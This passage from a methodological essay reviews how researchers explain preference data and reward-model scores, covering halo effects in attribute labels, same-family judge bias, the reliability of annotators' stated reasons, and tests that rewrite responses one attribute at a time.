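Coding each attribute in a separate call helps. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models grade each of the five skills in its own call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of the six models. But a model can still form an overall impression each time it reads the responses. Cao and colleagues used a separate prompt for each attribute, and the gap on factual accuracy still appeared. Having the coder quote evidence before it gives a label, as in the third prompt tested by Tapwal and colleagues, may help further, although nobody seems to have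 tested this on attribute labels for preference data.

### When the attribute restates the verdict

The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were told to pick the more helpful response, so saying that they chose one because it was "more helpful" restates their instructions without explaining the choice. Even perfectly accurate coding would not fix this.

Many attributes both describe a response and judge it. "Better written" and "more relevant", both in the sycophancy study, are partly praise. The "overly lengthy" principle from Inverse Constitutional AI describes a response's length, but the word "overly" also marks that length as a fault.

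Even a rating of an attribute that sounds factual can reflect the rater's overall opinion of a reply. HelpSteer2 is a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on several attributes, including correctness and overall helpfulness. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that these two ratings have a correlation of 0.94, so they share about 88% of their variation. Correctness may have largely determined how helpful people found a reply, or people may have rated replies as correct because they already liked them. The ratings alone can't show which. To find out whether people value correct answers, a researcher would need labels from someone who checked the facts without judging the reply as a whole.

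The same problem arises in research on written explanations. Researchers often score an explanation by how much it helps another model predict the answer. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A useful explanation would mention that Chuck Norris is a person and that people can ride horses. On one existing measure, explanations made of such facts scored 0.14 on average, while explanations that merely stated the answer scored 0.41.

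Their alternative measure ignores words that give the answer away. A small model finds those words, a second rewrites them to fit each possible answer, and a third learns to predict the answer without relying on them. The facts scored 0.12 on this measure, and the bare answers scored 0.04. An attribute like "more helpful" is equivalent to a bare answer, and it too can score very well on prediction.

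To test for circularity, researchers can drop the evaluative attributes and fit the regression again. They should choose which attributes to drop before seeing any weights, ideally with help from people who don't know the results. To identify evaluative attributes, they can ask whether calling a response "more X" would count as praise if they knew nothing else about it. If the predictions become much less accurate without these attributes, much of the original explanation was a restatement of the verdict.

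Replacing an evaluative attribute is often better than removing it. In the cactus example, "more helpful" could become "gives a specific amount of water", "warns about root rot" and "says when to water". These labels describe what the response contains without implying that people like it. The halo effect can still bias the new labels, but a disputed label is easier to check against the text.

### When one model family does every job

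WIMHF used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to name the features, label the pairs and compare the names with people's own explanations. If models in the same family share an error, it can pass through every stage. Suppose they all treat warmth as agreement. They could name a warmth feature "agrees with the user", label warm responses as agreeing, and accept "it was friendly" as an explanation that matches the name. Each step would seem to confirm the one before. There is no evidence that this happened in WIMHF, but checks by models in the same family would be unlikely to reveal it.

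Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, proposes a way for a model to validate its own labels when no reliable human labels exist. The test works by reconstruction:

1. The model labels a text, for example as negative in sentiment.
2. The same model writes new texts of the same kind, using that label.
3. Software measures how similar the new texts are in meaning to the original. The label fails if they are much less similar to it than texts written from that label usually are to one another.

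Two further conditions are meant to prevent circularity. The first, which Hansen calls annotation backtranslation, is that when the model labels the texts it has written, it must give back the label it started from. In Hansen's experiments, it must do so at least 90% of the time. The second, separation, is that texts written from different labels must differ clearly in meaning.

The test does catch some errors. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrongly labeled a passage from a bank's annual filing as discussing investments, the label failed. On a five-step sentiment scale, the model recovered the label "mostly negative" from its own texts only 5% to 7% of the time, which suggests it could not use that category consistently. For 200 sentences from financial news, 68% to 82% of the labels passed, depending on how much human coders had agreed about the sentences.

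Hansen acknowledges that the test cannot detect one kind of error. If the model reads positive texts as negative and negative ones as positive, and makes the opposite mistakes when writing, the errors cancel out and every check succeeds. Hansen considers this very unlikely because the two sets of mistakes would have to match exactly. That seems right for positive and negative sentiment.

For less clear-cut attributes, a single misunderstanding can make a model's labels and its writing wrong in the same way. If the model takes "agrees with the user" to mean "is warm", it will label a warm correction of the cactus owner as agreeing. Asked to write an agreeing response, it will write a warm one and then label that as agreeing too. Separation can also hold, because warm and cold texts differ clearly. Hansen argues that it is fair to expect a model to write what it can recognise, since it uses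 the same network for both, but the shared network is also why its mistakes in labelling and writing might match.

The reconstruction test therefore rules out the simplest kind of circularity, in which a model just confirms its own answer, but not a consistent misreading of the codebook. It also treats each label as valid unless there is evidence against it. One label passed with a similarity of 0.623, just above the minimum of 0.620. People could make the test much stronger by labelling the texts the model writes, which would expose a misreading if, for example, they found that its "agreeing" responses were merely warm.

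A more common precaution is to use models from different developers to propose, label and validate the attributes, but these models may still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, especially when the models came from the same developer, shared a base model or were each accurate. The most accurate models from different developers may therefore be less independent than they seem.

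Rao and Callison-Burch tested models that differed even more, comparing fast, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a system that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On all seven datasets with graded scales, these judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each dataset, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may have been defensible, since raters had disagreed on most of the items that more than one person rated. Even so, agreement between models from different developers is much weaker confirmation than agreement between independent people would be.

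Human coders are not necessarily independent either if they start from the model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers label 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 labels. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it. Some workers labeled alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions and could accept or reject them.

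| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that most people also applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels did not change, but its measured accuracy rose because the standard used to judge them had moved closer to them. Schroeder and colleagues point out that shared suggestions also raise intercoder reliability, so accuracy and reliability, two of the usual signs of good coding, can both improve without the labels becoming more valid. Some of the suggestions may have corrected real mistakes, but the scores would have risen either way. The people who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work any faster.

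Crowd workers may be especially easy to influence, but experts also accept suggestions. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts adopted 60% of the details that a model had extracted from texts. Accepting suggestions is sensible if they are good and the aim is to save time. But labels meant to validate a model, or to correct its weights, have to come from people who have not seen its answers.

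### When a related model made the choices

The choices discussed so far were made by people, but many preference datasets and chatbot rankings use a language model as the judge. If the coder belongs to the same model family as the judge, the two are likely to have similar preferences, and the labels may explain the choices well for that reason alone. In the formality example, a coder that copies 24% of its labels and whose preference matches 90% of the choices would produce a false advantage of 9.6 points instead of 6.

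Awuni and colleagues studied how a judge model's family affects its choices. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared the answers in pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and each answer got half a point if the two verdicts conflicted.

The researchers compared the support each model family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other three. Looking only at whether the Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers would be misleading, because those answers were the best overall and the other judges preferred them too.

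| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 points on average. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for quality and length, and when they added human judgments of which answer was better. Familiarity may be part of the cause. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, with each word or word fragment assigned about twice the probability on average, and accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues describe this only as an association.

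The study shows that judges favour answers from their own model family, but it is only indirect evidence about circular explanations because it includes no attribute labels. Its models are also from 2024. Still, a Qwen judge and a Qwen coder would probably both favour Qwen's answers. If this bias affects the coder's labels, it will appear in the regression as a set of reasons for the judge's preferences.

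A dataset can contain choices made by models even if its documentation says humans made them. Hansen cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models for their tasks. The share may well be lower for preference data, because the estimate comes from work that involved writing text, and picking one of two responses takes less effort.

The coder may also have been trained on the data it is explaining. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a second system that returns only probabilities, Perplexity's Decider, whose training data included HelpSteer2's attribute labels. It matched the human labels on that dataset 63% of the time, compared with 39% to 55% for the three language models. The Decider was also among the most accurate judges on several other datasets, so its training on HelpSteer2 may explain only part of the lead.

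Researchers should therefore record whether a person or a model made each choice, and analyse the two groups separately. They can also repeat the coding with a model unrelated to those that made the choices or wrote the responses. If an attribute carries weight only when the coder is from the same family as the model that made the choices, that weight probably reflects biases the two models share. Even when people made the choices, researchers should check whether the coder labels responses from its own family more favourably than other coders do. If it does, its labels partly reflect which model wrote the response.

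### What predicting new choices can show

Testing an explanation on new data is a partial check against circularity. If a regression fitted to one set of pairs predicts the choices in another, its labels must contain real information about what people prefer. The labels cannot be just noise, and the regression cannot have merely memorised its own data. The test also helps guard against principles that a model has made up to justify particular choices.

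But a coder's own preference also predicts new choices, and so do labels that copy it. Suppose a codebook has 24 attributes, all unrelated to the choice and to one another. The coder's preference matches 75% of human choices, and when labeling each attribute, the coder copies that preference on 24% of pairs, independently of the other attributes. Each label then matches the coder's preference only 62% of the time, but the 24 labels together reveal it about 88% of the time. The regression would then predict new choices correctly about 69% of the time (0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.25), even though the attributes themselves are unrelated to those choices.

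The sycophancy study also used 24 attributes and predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. The similarity doesn't show that its labels were copies, but accuracy at this level is compatible with a good deal of copying. Testing on held-out choices is no better at detecting evaluative attributes, because "more helpful" will predict new choices at least as well as old ones. It is also no better at detecting related judges and coders, because their shared taste will extend to new pairs.

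Held-out choices are more informative when researchers check the regression's accuracy only on pairs where the coder and the people prefer different responses. They can identify these pairs by asking the coder for its overall preference in a separate call. In the example with 24 meaningless attributes, the regression would be right on only about 12% of them, because it almost always predicts the coder's preference. Accuracy above half would be hard to explain by labels that copy the coder's overall preference, but accuracy well below half doesn't prove copying, since the coder may give some attributes more weight than people do.

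The test with reversed choices in Inverse Constitutional AI similarly showed that the principles contained something besides the model's own preferences, but that content could still fail to explain people's choices. A principle such as "select the less helpful response" would also have raised the model's agreement with the reversed choices, without identifying anything people disliked about the responses.

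## Whether people's stated reasons can serve as the standard

One way to check an explanation of someone's choice is to ask them why they made it, and some preference datasets include people's answers. Only the person who chose knows what they were thinking about, so their stated reasons contain information that no outside coder has. But people can leave out things that influenced them, and they can give sincere reasons for choices they never made.

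### What annotators write

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses and explain their choices in their own words. The explanations averaged four sentences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used a similar method for 40,476 pairs but asked for only one or two sentences. They used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

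Both teams summarised the explanations by counting those that contained certain keywords. An explanation with the word "accurate", for example, counted as mentioning correctness. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 49.5% of explanations mentioned coherence by this measure, 49.4% correctness and 31.2% verbosity.

These counts are a rough guide at best. "Response 2 is easy to understand" would count towards correctness because "understand" is on that list, and towards complexity because of "easy", but not towards coherence, which is supposed to include clarity. "Detailed" counts as verbosity even if the annotator meant that the response covered everything. The counts also don't separate praise from complaints, and "long" could be either. Wang and colleagues say the method is likely to miss many mentions, which it surely does, but the word lists also cast doubt on their claim that it is precise.

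Three sets of figures exist for HelpSteer2-Preference: the original keyword count, a recount in the later paper using the same keywords, and a classification by the language model Nemotron-4-340B.

| Attribute mentioned | HelpSteer3, keywords | HelpSteer2, original count | HelpSteer2, recount | HelpSteer2, classified by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
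| Coherence | 49.5% | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% |

The original count used one explanation per pair and the recount appears to use all of them, but that difference can hardly explain a rise from 12.9% to 67.7%. The recount is more plausible, because a four-sentence comparison will usually contain at least one of the 21 common words on the correctness list. Even without the original count, the order of the attributes depends on the method, since helpfulness ranks first in the model's coding and fourth in the recount.

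The annotators' instructions also shaped what they wrote. Before choosing, they rated both responses on the same five attributes that the researchers later looked for in their explanations. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, they were to rank responses by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence, and verbosity should normally have no direct effect. Annotators may therefore have mentioned correctness often because they were following the guidelines, or at least borrowing their vocabulary. They mentioned verbosity in 38.0% of explanations of choices between pieces of code, against 31.3% for general choices. Wang and colleagues think this is because the guidelines for code covered whether it had enough comments.

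The HelpSteer2 team also had the model look for the 24 attributes from the sycophancy study. Only 1.4% of explanations mentioned that a response matched the user's style or views. The team sees this as a sign that its guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. That may be right, since the annotators were judging answers to other people's prompts and the guidelines told them to prefer a response that pushed back on a false premise. But the figure could also be low because few people would consider "it agreed with the user" a respectable reason, so annotators might leave it out even if it had swayed them.

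### Stated reasons beside measured features

A better test compares people's stated reasons with their choices. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a website where users submit a dataset and a question, receive two analyses by different AI agents, and pick the better one before learning which models made them. The 779 users cast 2,038 votes and gave reasons for 1,751 of them by ticking one or more options from a short list. "More complete" was the most common reason (60.9%), followed by "more accurate" (48.5%), "better charts" (31.8%), "better report" (23.8%), "better code" (18.2%) and "faster" (11.1%).

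The researchers also measured nine features of each analysis and used logistic regressions to relate them to the votes, controlling for which models were competing. The table shows six of these features. An odds ratio of 1.5 means the odds of winning are 1.5 times as high for an analysis that exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on that feature.

| Feature | Odds ratio, feature on its own | Odds ratio, all nine features together |
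|---|---|---|
| More figures | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| Longer running time | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| More tables | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| More files | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| More words | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| More pages | 1.31 | 0.73 |

In the last column, only the first four ratios differ clearly from 1.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the stated reasons align closely with the measured features, since people praised completeness and charts, and analyses with more figures and tables tended to win. The broad pattern does fit, but "more complete" could refer to figures, tables, extra statistical checks or length, and these don't all seem to matter equally in the regression. Analyses with more words won more often, yet this advantage disappeared once the other features were held constant. A user who ticked "more complete" probably could not have said which of these features made the difference.

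Running time is harder to match with a reason. Slower analyses won more often, probably because running time reflects thoroughness that the other eight features miss. The list of reasons had no option for "took longer". It offered only merits of the winner, so people who chose an analysis because they disliked the other one could say so only in the free-text "other" box.

The comparison also uses totals, so it doesn't show whether a particular user's reason matched that user's choice. A closer check would be to count how many of the 556 votes tagged "better charts" went to the analysis with more or better charts.

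None of the nine features measures accuracy, the second most common reason. The nearest substitute is a set of 37 pairs in which three language models agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, while the models chose it in 68% to 78%. This is weak evidence that people who say they want accuracy actually care more about figures. With only 37 pairs, the users' true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, and the models decided which report was more correct. Users may also have valued accuracy but failed to spot the errors.

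### Influences that people do not report

Psychologists doubted stated reasons long before preference datasets existed. The classic case against them is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, presented to shoppers as a consumer survey, 52 people examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

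The interviewers then asked for reasons, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by using shared ideas to work out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by recalling how they made it. Their explanations are therefore right when the real influence was both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. If this is correct, raters deserve more trust when they say "response B got the date wrong" than when they don't mention length or which response appeared on the left.

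Agreement between a person and a model about the reason for a choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has probably learned from human writing the same common ideas about why people prefer things. Both could give the same reason without either having identified the cause. This caution applies to comparisons like the one between WIMHF's descriptions and annotators' explanations.

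Another of their experiments tested the halo effect by showing students an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half the students saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him act cold and intolerant. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their overall opinion of him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

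An annotator could make the same mistake about a response. She might rate it as correct because she liked it, then sincerely say that she liked it because it was correct. Asking the HelpSteer2 annotators would therefore not settle whether their correctness ratings drove their helpfulness ratings or the other way round.

These experiments show that such errors happen, but not how common they are. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Adair and Spinner (1981) argue in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes* that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that their new experiments did not rule out demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to give the answers they think are expected.

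*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a recent philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might not know that the right-hand position attracted her, yet still know that she compared the four pairs and judged the last one softest. On this view, the stockings study shows that people were unaware of one cause, but provides little evidence about whether people know how they decided.

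The stockings study is strong evidence against using the stated reasons in preference data to establish what influenced people's choices. It does not show whether those reasons are good evidence of what people had in mind.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Secretly switching people's choices tests that second use. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They let people choose between two options, handed them the rejected one as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain the choice. In the first such experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice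 blindness".

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to AI responses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page displayed the selected response and asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page displayed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps. Wu then sorted the explanations by which response they described.

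| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped-in response | 42 | 21.0% |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun, but didn't mention Venus or explain the name. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness.

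When an explanation relies on a detail swapped in after the choice, that detail cannot have been the participant's reason for choosing. Explanations written after unreported swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write. A researcher who reads a confident, specific explanation has no simple way to tell whether the person had it in mind while choosing.

When people did not report a swap and their explanation contained identifiable details, it described the response they had actually chosen 62% of the time (69 of 111), so they gave their original reasons more often than new ones. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation during or after the task. The 91% figure therefore does not mean that 91% of ordinary explanations are invented.

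The conditions also made the swaps easy to miss. Participants saw only one response while explaining, with no letter to identify it, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both in view. They also agreed with the original HH-RLHF choices only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close and that either response would have been acceptable. Finally, language models sorted the explanations. Wu checked the results by hand, but no person coded the explanations independently.

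### When there may be no preference to explain

Sometimes a person has no settled preference and has to make up any explanation on the spot. Survey researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many judgments used to train AI models are non-attitudes, or preferences that people construct in the moment from whatever catches their attention.

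PRISM contained 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had rated the same thing, or nearly the same thing, twice. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Forty-four of these 136 pairs involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

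The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the shares don't apply to ratings in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' interpretation of the content. A low score for a greeting may have reflected something else, such as a better reply the person had just seen.

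Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness. When people rated two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

People can give sincere reasons for ratings that are unstable. In another PRISM case, someone rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54. She might have explained the first score by calling the answer balanced and the second by calling it evasive, and both reasons could honestly reflect what she thought at the time. But neither would be a reliable standard for her preferences, and a codebook that included only one of them would explain only one of her ratings.

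If a form requires a choice and an explanation, people will give both even when they have no preference. HelpSteer2-Preference had no option for two equally good responses, partly to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.49 in the raw judgments and rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying judgments, pairs with large disagreements and pairs with no overall winner. The discarded judgments also came with explanations, and a reader can't tell from a fluent explanation that the same person might have chosen differently an hour later.

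Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their evidence also comes from scores given to one item at a time, and direct comparisons may be easier to make consistently. Preferences are likely to be least stable for close pairs and for questions about values.

### What stated reasons can test

Stated reasons are good at exposing gaps in a codebook. In an example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the user asks for a list marked with lower-case letters. The explanation lists capital letters and some factual errors as faults in one response. None of the 24 attributes in the sycophancy study covers following a specific instruction. The closest is relevance, but both responses are on topic. If many people mention something the codebook lacks, the researcher should add it and code the pairs again. This works even if people are wrong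 about what caused their choices, as long as they mention differences they noticed in the responses.

The people who sort the explanations should do so before they see the codebook, or they may fit unfamiliar reasons into its categories. The test can support the claim that an attribute matters but can't rule it out, because an attribute that nobody mentions may still matter, as the position of the stockings did.

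For the same reason, counting mentions is a poor way to rank attributes. Suppose formatting decides 40 of 100 choices, accuracy 30 and length 30. Half of the people in each group name the real influence, and the other half say "accuracy" because it sounds like the best reason. Accuracy then gets 65 mentions, formatting 20 and length 15. Formatting decided the most choices but ranks second, and a larger survey would give the same ranking.

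The best time to collect reasons is when people choose, while they can still see both responses. Even then, having to write an explanation may push some people towards the choice that is easier to defend. Researchers could test for this by asking only a random part of the sample for reasons and checking whether the two groups choose differently. Reasons that people give later also depend on memory, and Wu's participants mixed up the responses within moments of choosing, once they could no longer see both. People also often fail to repeat a choice even a few days later, so some would be defending a choice they would no longer make.

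Attribute ratings by people who did not make the choice are much better evidence of whether response A is more accurate than B than the chooser's stated reasons are. These raters have no need to defend the choice and can take time to check the facts, although a halo effect is still possible. Their ratings cannot show whether the person who chose A noticed the difference in accuracy or cared about it.

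Stated reasons and raters' labels are most useful together. If the cactus owner chose the less accurate response because she believed it was accurate, the raters' labels alone would misrepresent what she wanted, and her stated reason would help correct this. Neither she nor the raters can say whether she would have chosen B if A had been less agreeable, and finding out requires changing A.

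## Testing an explanation by changing the response

Even if every label is correct, an attribute weight estimated from existing pairs does not show that the attribute changed anyone's choice, because two responses to the same prompt usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would guess that the student chose Brown because it comes first alphabetically, but the choice alone fits both explanations.

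A false explanation can easily look convincing in a large dataset. Suppose people care only about how specific a response's instructions are, and choose the more specific response 65% of the time. Suppose also that the more specific response agrees more with the user in 70% of pairs. The response that agrees more then wins 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35), although agreement has no effect. Adding specificity to the regression would correct this, but only if the researcher had thought to include it in the codebook.

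### Rewriting one attribute

An experiment can do better because the researcher decides how the two responses differ:

1. The researcher takes a random sample of responses and writes a second version of each that differs on one attribute.
2. Coders who don't know the purpose of the study label both versions, on the target attribute and on others that may have changed, such as length and accuracy.
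3. People who have seen neither version choose between them, in random order. To study a reward model, the researcher has it score both versions instead.

Step 2 matters because researchers can usually assign texts at random but not the attributes within them, as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains. The comparison isolates an attribute's effect only if the attribute is unrelated to anything else in the texts that affects people.

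Suppose a researcher wants to know whether warmth makes people choose the correction in the cactus pair. A model rewrites response B to be warmer, keeping the advice about root rot, and in doing so lengthens it from 40 words to 60. The researcher does the same for many other prompts, and people choose the warm version 58% of the time. To find out how much of this is due to length, the researcher also writes a neutral 60-word version, which people choose over the original 55% of the time. On the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, the results are:

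warm, 60 words, against the original: 58%, a difference of 0.32

neutral, 60 words, against the original: 55%, a difference of 0.20

warm against neutral, both 60 words: σ(0.32 − 0.20) ≈ 53%

Most of the apparent effect of warmth came from the extra words. The last line is a prediction, so the researcher should also have people compare the two 60-word versions directly. Measuring an effect this small with any precision would take several thousand choices. Padding is an imperfect control, since 20 words of repeated advice may annoy people in a way that 20 kind words don't.

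Adjusting for length afterwards can't replace a good control. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on trust in chatbots, contextualising the answers also made them 21 words longer, while adding warmth left their length unchanged. When the researchers added length to their model of persuasion, the effect of contextualisation alone was no longer significant. They point out that this adjustment can't separate the effect of contextualisation from that of length, because the manipulation changed both.

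Some attributes can't be changed without changing others. A version of response B that agrees with the user about daily watering is also less accurate, so people's reactions to it would reflect both changes. To isolate agreement, the researcher would need prompts in which the user is right, or questions of taste with no correct answer.

### Correcting imperfect rewrites

Language models made such experiments easier to run, but they rarely change only what the researcher asks them to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed an early correction, which was to rewrite each response twice, and used it to measure how attributes of a response affect reward models' scores.

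Suppose a response has the attribute. GPT-4o first rewrites it to remove the attribute, then rewrites the result to put the attribute back. The two ways of estimating the effect are:

one rewrite: score(original) − score(attribute removed)

two rewrites: score(attribute restored) − score(attribute removed)

The second comparison is between two texts that GPT-4o has written, so anything it does to every text should cancel out. Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that an opening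 vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the other estimates got steadily worse.

The proof that the method works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption could fail in the warmth example. If the model adds 20 words to make a response warm and cuts them again to make it neutral, the warm version will still be longer, even after rewriting twice. Rewriting twice helps only if the model lengthens responses both when making them warm and when making them neutral.

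On several leading reward models, comparing existing responses gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the "length bias" attributed to reward models may come from how people measured it. They also note that judging whether a rewrite is good enough remains subjective.

### Explanations that have to survive an edit

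Reber and colleagues chose their attributes in advance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model, the explainer, to propose explanations of a reward model's scores, and use edits to find out which proposals hold up:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs that the reward model has scored, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. For a new pair, the explainer proposes several "mechanisms", short descriptions of behaviour that may have earned one response its higher score. An example is "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."
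3. Another model checks that the behaviour is clear in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other, and quotes short phrases as evidence.
4. An editing model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
5. The reward model scores the edited responses. A mechanism passes if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
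6. The explainer trains again, on 4,000 pairs, to prefer mechanisms that passed over mechanisms that failed.

After this training, the explainer can propose mechanisms for new pairs without any editing. He and colleagues tested it on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms for each. The table shows the share of mechanisms that passed in both directions. The ranges cover three versions of the explainer, built on different language models.

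| Source of the explanations | FsfairX reward model | Skywork reward model | Mistral reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer, before training on edits | 31.8–33.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 35.9–39.9% |
| Explainer, after training on edits | 44.4–48.4% | 38.0–41.4% | 42.9–45.3% |

Training on the edits clearly helped, and small models trained this way did better than GPT-4o. But for every reward model, more than half of their mechanisms still failed. GPT-4o's failed more than 60% of the time, so a study that asks a capable model to explain scores and accepts plausible answers may accept many wrong ones.

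The test is also fairly easy to pass. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of the mechanisms would pass. The pass rate for irrelevant edits could be higher still, because a clumsy change to a good response will often lower its score whatever the mechanism. He and colleagues compared the quality of their edits with that of random ones, but they give no such comparison for pass rates.

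An explanation passes the test if the edit moves the score in the predicted direction, however slightly. For the question "Why are waves always on land?", one response scored 4.63 and the other −4.16. One proposed explanation was that the better response invited the user to specify the type of wave. Removing the invitation lowered that response's score by 0.31, which passes but is less than 4% of the gap between the two responses. Adding an invitation to the worse response raised its score by 2.47, but the edit also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon.

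Another edit shows how hard it is to change only one feature of a response. The prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the weaker response stated both that cattle have wings or the ability to fly and that they are not naturally capable of flight. The editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. This counted as evidence that the reward model favors direct answers, but it could equally be evidence that it favors correct ones.

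He and colleagues also picked out the mechanisms that seemed unrelated to quality, such as padding and more formal wording, and added them to rejected responses. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the better response. On a test of resistance to superficial tricks, FsfairX's score rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, and the Mistral model's from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised them to 74.8% and 76.2%. The additional gain suggests that some of the mechanisms were real, though the additional gain for Skywork was less than half a point.

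### When a model writes, edits and checks

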